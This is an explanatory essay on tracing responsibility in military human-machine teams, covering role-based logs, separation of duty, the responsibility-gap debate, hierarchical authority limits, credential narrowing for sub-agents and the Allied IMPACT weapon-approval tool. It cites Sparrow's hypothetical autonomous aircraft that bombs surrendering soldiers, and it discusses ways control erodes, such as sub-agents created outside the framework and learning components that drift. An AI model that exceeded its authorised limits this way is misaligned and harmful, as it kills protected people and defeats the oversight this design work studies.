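# Tracing who decided what in human-machine teams: role-based logs and checks against procedure

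## Roles, permissions, logs and the problem of responsibility

A role-based log records what each member of a team did, in which role and under what authority. Organisations have tied computer permissions to job functions for decades. Armed forces, rescue services and companies now run teams in which some members are machines. After an accident or a wrongful strike, investigators have to find out which person or machine made each decision, whether they had the authority to make it, and whether the team followed its own procedure.

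A hypothetical team flies one armed drone. Recognition software labels what it detects in the video. Sergeant Lind, the sensor operator, steers the camera, accepts or rejects the labels and can request an engagement. Captain Osei, the legal adviser, reads each request and records an opinion. Major Haddad is the tasking authority, the command position that approves or refuses the request. Corporal Reyes, the vehicle operator, flies the drone and releases the weapon. The required order is label, request, legal opinion, approval, release.

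### Users, roles and permissions

Role-based access control lets users do only what their roles allow. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn introduced a formal model in 1992. Rival versions followed, and *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) gave them a single vocabulary. The current standard, which the US standards agency NIST lists as INCITS 359-2012, has the same basic components as the 2001 proposal.

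The model starts from sets of users, roles, operations (such as "approve") and objects (such as "engagement request 118"). A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. Two relations connect these sets:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, contains pairs such as (Haddad, tasking authority).
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES, where PRMS is the set of permissions, contains pairs such as (approve engagement requests, tasking authority).

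Haddad gets her powers only through her role. When she moves to another post, an administrator deletes one pair from UA and adds one for her successor, who then has the same powers.

Users work in sessions. Each session belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of the roles assigned to him or her. The session then permits whatever any of its active roles permits:

avail_session_perms(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), for every r in session_roles(s)

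When Haddad presses "approve", a function called CheckAccess determines whether that union covers approving request 118, and returns yes or no.

Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being. They note that the definition could be extended to machines and "intelligent autonomous agents", but leave these out for simplicity. The drone team needs the extension, because otherwise the recognition software cannot be included in UA and its labels have no author.

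The check also depends only on the roles active now, not on earlier events, so Reyes has permission to release the weapon whether or not Haddad has approved anything. Having a permission therefore differs from having authorised power, which is the range of actions a position may take without referring to its superior. Designers can add a lock that blocks the release until an approval exists. Reviewers can also compare the log with the required procedure afterwards, which is called conformance checking.

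### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is the rule that one person may not take two steps of the same task, such as making a request and approving it. According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, the rule is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error would require several people to collude.

In the static form, an administrator specifies a set of roles and a number n of at least 2, and the system blocks any assignment that would give a user n or more roles from the set. For the drone team, the rule would be ({sensor operator, tasking authority}, 2). A purchasing department with four roles might set n at 3, so that nobody holds three of them.

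The dynamic form uses the same kind of pair but limits which roles a user may have active at the same time. For example, a shop employee may hold both the cashier and cashier supervisor roles but has to drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor.

Dynamic separation is too weak for the drone team. Lind could request an engagement as sensor operator, drop that role, switch to tasking authority and approve his own request without ever having both roles active at once. The formal definition also counts roles separately in each session, so two open sessions with one role each would satisfy it, even though the accompanying text describes limits "within or across" a user's sessions.

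Basing roles on rank can also defeat the separation, because the model lets senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. If a designer copied the chain of command into the software, the tasking authority would gain every permission of the sensor operator, including the permission to make requests. The proposed standard therefore forbids putting two roles from one line of inheritance into the same static rule. Haddad's role must not inherit the permissions of Lind's, even though she outranks him.

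### From a permission check to a log entry

The 2001 proposal prescribes no log format, but when the system checks a request it already holds most of what investigators will need: the session, which identifies the user, the active roles, the operation and the object. A routine that records these each time CheckAccess grants or refuses a request produces the core of a role-based log. The entry for Haddad's approval might look like this.

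| Field | Entry | Use in an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 14:07:32 UTC | Places the step before or after the others |
| Actor | Haddad (human) | Identifies someone to question |
| Session | 5521, opened 13:40 with a smart card | Shows how the system identified her |
| Role | Tasking authority | Gives the position in which she acted |
| Operation and object | Approve; engagement request 118 | Fixes what she did, and to what |
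| Authority | Permission to approve engagement requests, attached to the role since 1 March | Shows why the system let her |
| Result | Allowed | Separates acts from failed attempts |
| Information shown | Label "armed pickup", score 0.91, software version 4.2; legal opinion 118-L | Links the approval to earlier steps |

The bottom row gives the decision's provenance, a linked record of how it came about. This record includes what was on Haddad's screen, though she may not have read all of it.

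SailPoint, a vendor of identity software, says the usage logs of role-based systems cover the user, the resource, the action, the time and the duration. That is enough to find out who opened a file, but the drone team needs more, because "Haddad approved 118" does not show whether approving was her job that afternoon. Military procedures are written for positions, so a reviewer who has only names must first work out from duty rosters who held which position. The log also needs names. If it recorded only roles, it would show a request by the sensor operator and an approval by the tasking authority, and nobody could tell that Lind had held both roles.

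The role field is hard to fill in because core role-based access control requires that users be able to exercise several roles at once, and CheckAccess returns only whether any of them grants the permission. If two active roles both grant it, the designer has to make the user choose one, or the role recorded in the log will be a guess. The authority field is also hard to fill in, because the review functions in the proposed standard return only current assignments, and the function that lists a role's permissions is optional. An inquiry in September needs the assignments of 12 March, so the log has to include every change that administrators make to user assignments (UA) and permission assignments (PA).

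All of this depends on each account being used by only one person. Suppose the night shift leaves Haddad's terminal logged in and whoever sits down uses it. The log still has a name in every row, but the name doesn't reliably show who acted. Separation of duty also fails, because the system checks only that the request and the approval come from different accounts. Lind can approve his own request from Haddad's terminal, and the system will record two users.

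A software agent that works through a person's account causes a similar problem. If an assistant program can press "approve" in Haddad's session, the log entry looks the same whether she pressed the button, told the program to press it or knew nothing about it. The program also gets every permission of her active roles, though it may only need to read requests. The obvious fix is to register the program as a separate user, with a narrow role and an extra field for the person it acts for. Even then, separate accounts do not always provide independent judgments. If one model both labels the vehicle and drafts the legal opinion, the log lists two actors, but the same model's errors can affect both the label and the opinion.

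### Traceability, explainability, accountability, liability

Suppose Reyes releases the weapon and the "armed pickup" turns out to be a farmer's truck carrying irrigation pipes.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who or what made a decision, on what information and under what authority. The log above provides much of it.

Explainability concerns the reasons for the machine's output. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of human teams that work with drone swarms, gives the example of a screen message telling an operator that the software prioritised something because of an 85% thermal match and a motion anomaly. A score of 0.91 on its own does not include such reasons. Investigators may know to the second when the software labelled pipes as weapons but have no idea why it did so.

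Accountability is a relation between people in which one owes an answer and another may demand it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts the person who has to justify what they did with an eyewitness, who only reports what happened. A log can replace the eyewitness, but it cannot replace Haddad, who has to justify their own actions.

Legal liability depends on which law applies. Kiener notes that proof of due care makes no difference under strict liability. Criminal responsibility, however, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*). The same log row might therefore be enough to win the farmer's family compensation but far from enough to convict Haddad.

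Longo also outlines which records would provide evidence about each role: mission logs and intervention records for the operator, authorisation procedures for the commander, and design reviews and technical audits for the engineers who built the interface. Those engineers make their choices long before a mission, so a log that starts at take-off omits them. Longo expects that, unless responsibility is explicitly allocated by role, the operator nearest the system will become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure over which he or she had little control. Longo also warns that traceability requirements may "merely demonstrate control on paper".

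### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about control and not about records, but his argument implies that where machines learn, even a complete record could leave nobody to blame. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only if they have control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who has control. The maker specifies how the device will behave, and the operator who switches it on accepts what follows. A man who burns down his house with a candle he was using properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

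Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard the crossing was, and that drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it. Even a perfect log would not close the gap, because the programmer's defence would stand even if engineers could retrieve the exact image and estimate that led the vehicle into the hole.

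This argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, since no test before delivery can cover what they will learn later. How far it applies to the drone team depends on whether anyone altered the recognition software between testing and flight. If nobody did, its makers had a fixed version to test, and an inquiry can ask whether they ever tested it on a truck full of pipes. Recording the version number in the log would help the inquiry establish whether the software had changed.

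Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, examines the problem of responsibility in war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He considers the programmers first, but they may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a machine that makes its own choices will make some that they could not foresee. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, the commanding officer is like a gunner who accepts that shells can stray. But if it really chooses its own targets, blaming the officer means blaming him for decisions he did not control. No one can punish the machine either, because punishment requires suffering that would move us as a person's does. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too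 little to be held responsible themselves. In his view, a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow was writing about future machines. He grants that existing weapons are closer to artillery, and that having a human approve each use of lethal force avoids the dilemma in the short to medium term. But one of his doubts about approval applies to Haddad. He describes a planned cockpit display in which a computer turns sensor data into icons already marked as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible when the icon is wrong. Haddad likewise approved a label and a score without ever seeing an armed man.

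### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the kind of control that would keep a person responsible. Being "in the loop" is not enough, since that person could be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from Horowitz and Scharre. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and to respond differently if these changed. One image classifier failed this requirement even though it told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Recognition software that had learned to find weapons by looking for long thin objects on trucks would have the same defect, and its log would look excellent until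 the software mistook a farmer's tools for weapons.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Tracing differs from traceability. Even if the log leads straight to Haddad, she does not meet the requirement if nobody had told her that the software confuses pipes with gun barrels and she had no way of finding out. The inquiry then has to look for someone who does meet it among those who trained her, bought the software or designed the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have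 a duty to check that a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control of an autonomous weapon even if no human takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be close in time or space, and that a recognised system of duties is a necessary part of it, but they do not accept that present rules will be enough for every future weapon. A log that shows perfect compliance is therefore evidence of one part of control, but little evidence of whether the software tracked anything that mattered.

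### Replies to the gap

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Kiener thinks the problem is instead that too many people are responsible. On his account, people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an answer, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and failed. Kiener then replaces the driver with an autonomous system and considers the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users who were involved.

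On Kiener's account, the people in the log for request 118 probably owe the farmer's family an answer, and so do several people outside it. The account describes persuasively what decent people do after an accident, though Kiener calls it an inference to the best explanation, not a knockdown argument. But he separates answering from blame, and someone who shows due care can avert blame. Sparrow was looking for someone to put on trial, so the two could agree about everything that happened in the strike and both be right.

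Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), as summarised by Longo, distinguish four responsibility gaps, which helps to separate these disputes. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain the decision to others, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it. Kiener's argument identifies people who owe explanations, but it does not narrow the culpability gap.

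In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, a "blank check". A role-based log could record that agreement. This record would answer the complaint that the army had blamed an unsuspecting officer, but it would not give the officer any more control over the weapon, and lack of control was Sparrow's objection.

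*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proved that, for some teams, no division of responsibility among individual members can meet four demands at once. Members get a share only if they contributed causally, and no share may exceed what the member could foresee. For every type of outcome, somebody must have more than a trivial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. These demands conflict when humans and machines influence one another in a loop and the machines are autonomous enough from people in how they act and form beliefs. The limits on foresight then leave part of the responsibility with nobody, and more auditing does not help unless the machines become less autonomous. The drone team has such a loop, since Lind points the camera where labels appear and the labels depend on where he points it. But its machines probably aren't autonomous enough for the demands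 to conflict as long as Haddad approves every strike.

The theorem holds within a formal model, and its requirement that shares of responsibility cover the whole can be disputed. Matthias describes losses for which society blames nobody and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Haddad, Lind and the engineer who chose the training pictures can also each owe the farmer's family a full answer in Kiener's sense, because an answer does not get smaller when more people owe it.

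## A proposal to limit what each human and machine position may do

Core role-based access control checks whether an active role permits an act, but not whether someone else should have been asked first. Tony Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, adds that second check to every position in a team. He starts from the requirement that an inquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to "an identifiable person, or role-holder" in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

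The requirement comes from the law on automated vehicles. The English and Scottish Law Commissions concluded in 2022 that a vehicle is either legally autonomous or not. If it is, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible; otherwise, the driver is. The Commissions also wanted data kept for accident inquiries. Responsibility is harder to assign in Gillespie's teams because tasks move between people and machines during the work, so the equivalent of the driver can change from minute to minute. He therefore gives each team a single human Team Leader, who is responsible for what the team does.

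### What a node contains

Gillespie takes his structure from 4D/RCS, a reference architecture for unmanned vehicles that covers a military chain of command from headquarters down to the motors. Each position, human or machine, is a node with the same five parts:

- Sensory processing interprets incoming data and reports it upward.
- A knowledge database holds information that all nodes on the same level share.
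- A world model keeps a current picture of the situation and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
- Value judgement ranks the possible actions against success criteria.
- The behaviour generator acts, or sets goals for the nodes below.

Information travels across a level and up to the top, but orders travel only from a behaviour generator to those directly beneath it, and each node has exactly one superior. If two superiors could direct the same camera, an inquiry would first have to work out whose order the camera had followed. With one superior per node, every act can be traced up a single chain of positions. When two nodes on a level need the same camera, the node above them settles the conflict.

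Each node has its own authorised power and must refer any action beyond that power to its superior. Designers set these limits for machines, and an organisation's management rules set them for people. The superior can change a limit temporarily if its own predictions allow. The Team Leader can also tighten the limits of a node she no longer trusts, so that it refers doubtful actions to her before taking them.

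A node applies its limits twice. When a task arrives, the node checks that the task is within its powers. It then predicts the consequences of several plans and ranks the feasible ones. The behaviour generator checks the best plan against the limits. If the limits forbid that plan, the node tries another. If they forbid all of them, it carries out a fail-safe plan and informs its superior, which goes through the same steps with its own powers. A problem that no machine is allowed to settle goes to the Team Leader.

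### One truck, five levels

The drone team fits Gillespie's five levels if it gains some software in the middle. The limits below are invented.

| Level | Position | May do alone | Must refer upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major Haddad, Team Leader | Set goals; approve engagements | Anything outside her own orders |
| 2 | Interface software | Translate her goals for the machines; show her problems | Any change to her goals |
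| 3 | Task manager software | Move cameras and identification tasks between nodes | Engagement requests |
| 4 | Identification software | Label vehicles that score 0.80 or more | Lower scores; use of another task's camera |
| 4 | Sergeant Lind | Label any vehicle | Engagement requests |
| 5 | Cameras | Turn and zoom within an assigned area | Leaving that area |

Haddad wants every vehicle on the valley road identified before dark. The interface turns this into a goal with a priority, and the task manager splits it into a search task and an identification task, each with one camera. At 15:20 a truck with long objects on its bed scores 0.62. The identification software is not allowed to label this truck or take a second look with the search camera, so it marks the truck "unidentified" and reports to the task manager.

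The task manager can see both tasks and may move work between nodes. It assigns the truck to Lind and lends him the search camera for four minutes. Lind sees irrigation pipes and enters "farm truck". The result is reported up the hierarchy and the camera returns to the search. Haddad doesn't need to be told, but she can look up every step. If Lind had seen weapons, he would have requested an engagement. That request would have gone to Haddad, because no software is allowed to answer it.

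A role-based log of these ten minutes would show why a person labelled this truck when software labelled the others. It would also show that software gave a sergeant an order. Gillespie accepts this arrangement, in which people at Level 4 take their tasks from the automated manager. Responsibility for an automated node then lies with the Team Leader or with the organisation that designed or maintains it. The proposal does not settle which of them is responsible, though an inquiry would be trying to establish that.

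Lind also needs time to look at each picture, while software can hand over a task in milliseconds. Gillespie says that people must get enough time and information for a considered decision, and he treats measuring how much they need as an open problem. His interface would monitor signs of overload, such as slow responses. If the software refers twenty trucks in ten minutes, the log records twenty correct transfers even though Lind, who has full authority over every one, has no chance to look at them properly.

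The top of the hierarchy may also be the wrong place to send a problem. In one of Gillespie's examples, a care robot's Team Leader is the elderly person it looks after. The robot offers her an approved medicine and she refuses it, as the law allows. Level 2 orders another offer in five minutes. After several refusals, the system alerts a medical professional outside the hierarchy, because the person at the top is the one refusing.

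### When a component learns

Suppose the identification software keeps learning in flight, and by the third day it gives higher scores to trucks with long loads. Gillespie warns about cases like this, in which a superior node requests an action from a subordinate whose behaviour has changed and gets an unexpected response. Both then try to correct the problem, which probably makes the confusion worse.

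He proposes allowing learning in every part of a node except the behaviour generator. A plan produced by a learning algorithm is one option among several and must pass the same fixed check as the rest. Engineers may use AI to develop tools for that check, but they must ensure that the tools do not evolve after installation. The level above must authorise any change to a world model, and the log could record that authorisation. Designers can also add triggers that send certain critical actions to the Team Leader before they happen.

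A node can still make errors of any size within these limits. On the third day the software labels pipes as weapons, but it doesn't exceed its power because the truck's score of 0.91 satisfies the 0.80 rule. The Mars vehicle in Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap has the same problem. Driving forward was presumably permitted, and a rule against driving into holes would have helped only if the vehicle's learned picture of the ground had included the hole. The behaviour generator tests predicted consequences, so it doesn't catch errors in the prediction. Limits are more dependable when they rest on something the learning component doesn't produce, such as the drone's position or a physical lock on the weapon.

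Gillespie is more worried about the higher levels. The check is in effect a test of whether an action's consequences would be reasonable, and "reasonable" is a legal and social term. At the lower levels, engineers can mostly turn it into technical bounds. Higher up, the limits involve interpreting laws. AI might handle such vague standards better than fixed rules do, but using it there would undermine the fixed check. He wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to work out these limits together, and he concedes that the burden of safety falls on whoever specifies what a node must refer upward. In the example, that is the engineer who chose 0.80, so the log should include that engineer's name. Gillespie applies his design to scenarios on paper and reports no trials, so it is unknown how often real teams would refer too much or too little.

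### Credentials that can only narrow

Gillespie's limits apply within one team. Software agents can now create further agents and deal with agents from other organisations. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep limits in force when they do. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an Australian proposal, registers each AI system to a legal person, such as a company or a defence organisation. A signed credential states what the system may do. Before each governed act, software checks the act against the relevant legal instruments. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it to a central system for a decision or escalate it to a responsible person.

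A system that creates a sub-agent has to give it a credential derived from its own, and each derived credential can only narrow the authority above it:

authority(sub-agent) ⊆ authority(delegator)

The system records the sub-agent under its creator, so the sub-agent's acts remain attributable to the same legal person after it no longer exists. Revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it.

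Gillespie's authorised powers do not have to nest in this way, which matters for separation of duty. Captain Osei gives legal opinions and Haddad does not. If Osei's credential derived from Haddad's, Haddad would need the power to give legal opinions too, and their duties would no longer be separate. The two credentials therefore need different origins. Blycha and colleagues describe a suitable clause for this case, which can block a class of engagement until the separately administered checks of a commander and a legal officer both allow it.

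They are also stricter about learning. Their check verifies that the running system is still the registered one, and an unauthorised learning update is grounds for revoking its authority. Software that had drifted from 0.62 to 0.91 could lose its authority at the next verification, whereas Gillespie's design would let it keep labelling. The stricter rule seems right for weapons, because the required legal review examined the earlier version.

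The scheme has gaps, several of which Blycha and colleagues list. A drone that is out of contact works from its last stored limits until they expire, so a revocation may reach it late. A sub-agent created outside the framework has no credential and no ceiling, and registered parties can only refuse to deal with it. The system does not prevent an officer from approving something without reading it, though it records the approval under the officer's name. The scheme's effect on unlawful acts has yet to be tested in the planned simulations.

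### What each position owes

Both designs specify what a position may do, while the accountability matrix that Longo sketches for human-swarm teams specifies each position's duties. Interface engineers must display uncertainty faithfully, and operators must stay attentive and decide when to intervene. Commanders must set lawful objectives and acceptable risk thresholds. The organisation's management must provide training and continuous evaluation, and distribute the roles clearly.

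The matrix follows a principle that Longo takes from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. Lind had the authority to label the twenty trucks but not the ability, so under this principle much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set his workload. The hierarchy does not show this. A matrix cannot enforce anything, and Longo offers this one only as a simplified example. But a team could add a row for each automated node, naming the person at the supplier who is responsible for its limits. That would meet Gillespie's requirement better than a reference to "the organisation".

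### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, no one can fill in a table of this kind. Let ρᵢ be member i's share of the responsibility for a type of outcome, and let κᵢ be the probability of that outcome given i's action and what i knew at the time. Their four axioms are that ρᵢ is 0 unless i's action affects the outcome, that ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, that at least one share reaches a fixed minimum above 0, and that the shares add up to 1.

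The theorem assumes that there is a loop of influence between humans and machines, and that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and a policy of its own. It also assumes that members have some foresight of the outcomes they can affect and of no others, and that influences around a loop settle into one stable result.

Each machine gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that it does something its supervisor would have been very unlikely to choose. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The machine's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the machines in such loops.

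For the proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga take the smallest loop, with c members, and an outcome that only those members can affect. A lemma says that no member's foresight of this outcome exceeds 1 − Λ. The shares can then add up to at most c(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/c

This threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. In a loop of two with Λ = 0.6, each member can carry at most 0.4 of the responsibility, so 0.2 belongs to nobody.

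The arithmetic is sound, but the lemma is false in general because it equates independence with unpredictability. Nine times out of ten, a machine might, for reasons of its own, do something its supervisor would not choose. If both its scores are 0.9, the lemma caps the supervisor's foresight at 0.19. But anyone who has watched the machine for a week would expect it to disobey with a probability of about 0.9.

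The axioms can still conflict, but autonomy need not be the cause. They measure foresight as a probability, and most accidents are improbable. If five members of an all-human team each put the chance of hitting a farmer at 5%, their shares can add up to no more than 0.25. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which it rarely does for a rare accident. Courts use a different test. In Australian case law that Blycha and colleagues cite, a risk is foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful. The computer experiments on synthetic teams do not help, because they calculate the threshold and the unallocated share from equivalent formulas, so the results were bound to agree.

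Even if the lemma held, a strict hierarchy would give a team little protection from the theorem. The theorem exempts teams in which influence runs only one way, such as those where officials review AI drafts and the software gets no feedback in the same decision cycle. In Gillespie's hierarchy, influence runs both ways, because orders go down, reports go up, and Haddad changes her orders in response to the reports. She and the interface software therefore form a loop of two, which has the lowest possible horizon. Referral strengthens such loops because its purpose is to bring a human answer back to the machines in the middle of a decision.

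Authorised power does not keep executive autonomy low either, because that score compares a machine's action with what the supervisor would have chosen, not with what she allowed. Suppose search software may fly any of twenty routes, and Haddad would almost always pick one of three. If the software picks one of the others on 16 flights out of 20, its executive autonomy is 0.8, although it has never exceeded its limits. If its epistemic autonomy is 0.7, its compound autonomy is 0.56, which is above the horizon for a loop of two.

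The hierarchy is usually below the horizon anyway, because Λ is a minimum. If the interface only translates Haddad's goals, its compound autonomy is close to 0. Λ is then also close to 0, so the whole team is below the horizon regardless of what the search software does. By this measure, a designer could make any team accountable by adding one machine with almost no autonomy to a loop, though nobody would understand the other machines any better.

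A better reason to doubt that the theorem applies is that the model of the team leaves out whoever set the limits. The proof requires an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. The engineer who chose 0.80 is outside the loop, but that choice determines which trucks reach Lind and which the software labels by itself. Once the model includes the engineer, the proof no longer works for those outcomes, and the inquiry can question the engineer too.

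## Allied IMPACT: approval steps and decision records in one command system

Gillespie tried his design only on paper scenarios. By then, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US had built and tested Allied IMPACT, a research system that has several of the same parts and lets one person command many uncrewed vehicles. One of its tools leads the operator through the approvals needed to fire a weapon, another checks plans against policies, and a third records which people and programs contributed to each decision.

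The main trial took place in November 2018 at Jervis Bay in Australia, during an exercise called Autonomous Warrior. According to Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, a single operator managed 17 vehicles, including six real ones in the air, at sea and on land. The system combined 22 components from 14 organisations. In *Case Study*, an Australian defence review of the ethical risks of such systems, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) estimate that the operator could replace at least 68 people. They multiplied the 17 vehicles by the four or so people that an uncrewed vehicle usually needs, although most of the 17 existed only in simulation. Replacing a crew of that size would still deprive an inquiry of dozens of witnesses who had each watched one vehicle closely, leaving it with one operator who had to divide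 their attention among all 17.

### Plays and working agreements

As in American football, the operator gives orders by calling "plays" prepared in advance, such as "inspect a point" or "search an area". Software proposes a vehicle and a route, and the operator accepts the proposal or picks another. The Task Manager program turns events and chat messages into tasks, and the Plan Monitor checks missions under way for problems such as a vehicle running low on energy.

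The operator sets "working agreements" that determine which tasks the software may carry out without the operator's approval. These agreements give the software authorised power in Gillespie's sense. Gaetjens and her co-authors add that commanders approve the system's autonomous functions in advance, as part of its design. So when the software reroutes an aircraft, its permission may come from a setting the operator chose that morning or from a decision a commander made years earlier.

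### The Authority Pathway

Weapons have a stricter procedure. Canadian defence researchers developed the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, which they describe in *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021). In their earlier simulator trials, crews operating uncrewed aircraft lost track of the situation while engaging a target, and their missions failed. Some crews did not consider the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict at all. The researchers analysed the decisions involved and built a tool that shows everyone which steps are complete and which come next.

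Gaetjens and colleagues count nine steps in the version built into Allied IMPACT, but they do not list them. Hou and colleagues count ten in the Canadian tool. Their account of the procedure, for a person whom the crew has watched for some time, gives this sequence:

| Stage | Who acts | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target positively | Crew members complete a checklist; the crew commander, usually the pilot, validates it | The crew has found and located the person |
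| Authorise the use of force | Crew commander requests; tasking authority grants or denies | A confirmed identification checklist |
| Estimate collateral damage | Crew, with software that did this automatically in the 2018 trial | Authorisation to use force |
| Plan the weapon engagement | Crew, at the same time as the estimate | Authorisation to use force |
| Authorise weapon release | Crew commander requests; tasking authority grants or denies | A confirmed estimate and plan |
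| Mark the target with a laser, if needed | Crew, sometimes for another aircraft's weapon | Authorisation to release |
| Release the weapon | Crew | All earlier stages |

The crew must also keep the target in view throughout. Afterwards it assesses the damage, but that lies outside the numbered steps.

The tasking authority thus decides twice, first based on who the target is, and then also on the weapon and the harm it is likely to do to others. In the drone team from the earlier sections, Major Haddad approves once, so the record doesn't show whether she considered the farmhouse next to the truck. With two approvals, she could accept the identification at 14:07 and refuse the release at 14:15 because of the farmhouse, and the log would show which problem stopped the strike.

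Each role has its own screen with its own permissions, a form of role-based access control. A shared display shows everyone the state of the engagement but accepts no input. Crew members can fill in checklists and ask others to act. Only the crew commander can send a request to the tasking authority, and only the tasking authority can answer it. Experimenters have a separate screen where they can replay the engagement and mark moments such as a loss of sight of the target.

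The tool also makes release depend on the earlier steps, which ordinary role-based access control does not do. If a checklist is incomplete, the tasking authority can flag the missing or inadequate items and return the request with instructions. The display then shows why the step has stalled. If the collateral damage estimate conflicts with the tool's programmed rules, the software blocks a lethal launch and suggests a non-lethal option to the tasking authority.

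Returned requests are valuable evidence. Suppose Haddad rejects request 118 because nobody has confirmed that the men by the truck are armed, and it comes back forty seconds later with the box ticked. An inquiry can ask Sergeant Lind what he saw in those forty seconds, which nobody would know to ask if the log contained only the completed checklist.

The steps also vary with the mission. When troops on the ground come under fire, the crew follows a different procedure than it does for a target it has watched for hours. The tool can detect such a change from other systems' data, or the crew can make it by hand. The log therefore needs to record which procedure was in force at each moment and who or what selected it. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake a lawful short procedure for a long one with steps missing.

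Allied IMPACT weakens one of the tool's safeguards. The tool was originally designed for a crew in which analysts complete a checklist and the commander validates it. With only one operator, the same person may do both. The tasking authority is still separate from the operator, but it now has to catch errors that a second crew member might have noticed first.

### What the 2018 trial measured

Seven military experts from the four countries took part. In six live trials, an experienced operator commanded real and simulated vehicles while the experts watched and commented. The scenarios involved smugglers, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. In seven one-hour simulated trials, the experts took the controls themselves and dealt with 35 tasks.

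Pongracic and colleagues report that the operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average. They took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and 69 seconds to answer commanders' queries. Query times varied widely, with a spread of 45 seconds, and more than 95% of the answers were accurate. The experts rated their situational awareness as high and their workload as acceptable, though they dropped some less important tasks. Six of the seven saw great value in the concept for future operations.

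Thirty-five tasks an hour means one every 103 seconds, roughly the time the operators needed to respond to a single intruder, so it is not surprising that they dropped some tasks. To establish who was accountable, the log would have to show whether the operator chose to drop a task, handed it to the software or never noticed it.

Four of the seven experts put the Authority Pathway among the system's top three strengths. One said that it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". But Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was too complex to assess individual tools separately, and they report no comparison of engagements with and without the Authority Pathway. Pongracic's team lists the accuracy of weapon engagements among its measures but gives no result for it. The trial shows that a small group of experienced users liked the tool. Hou's team also claims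 that it reduces engagement times and errors, which is plausible but unproven.

According to Gaetjens and colleagues, operators complained that they sometimes couldn't tell which of several engagements the tool was referring to. The review warns that a mistake with the tool could leave an operator liable for war crimes.

Suppose requests 118 and 119 are both open. While Haddad studies the collateral damage estimate for 118, an isolated truck, the display switches to 119, a truck outside a clinic, and she presses "approve". The log will correctly record that Haddad, as tasking authority, approved request 119, and every step will be complete, but she never meant to approve that strike. To detect the error, an inquiry would need a record of what each screen showed and when it changed. A better design would prevent the error by putting the request number and a picture of the target on the button.

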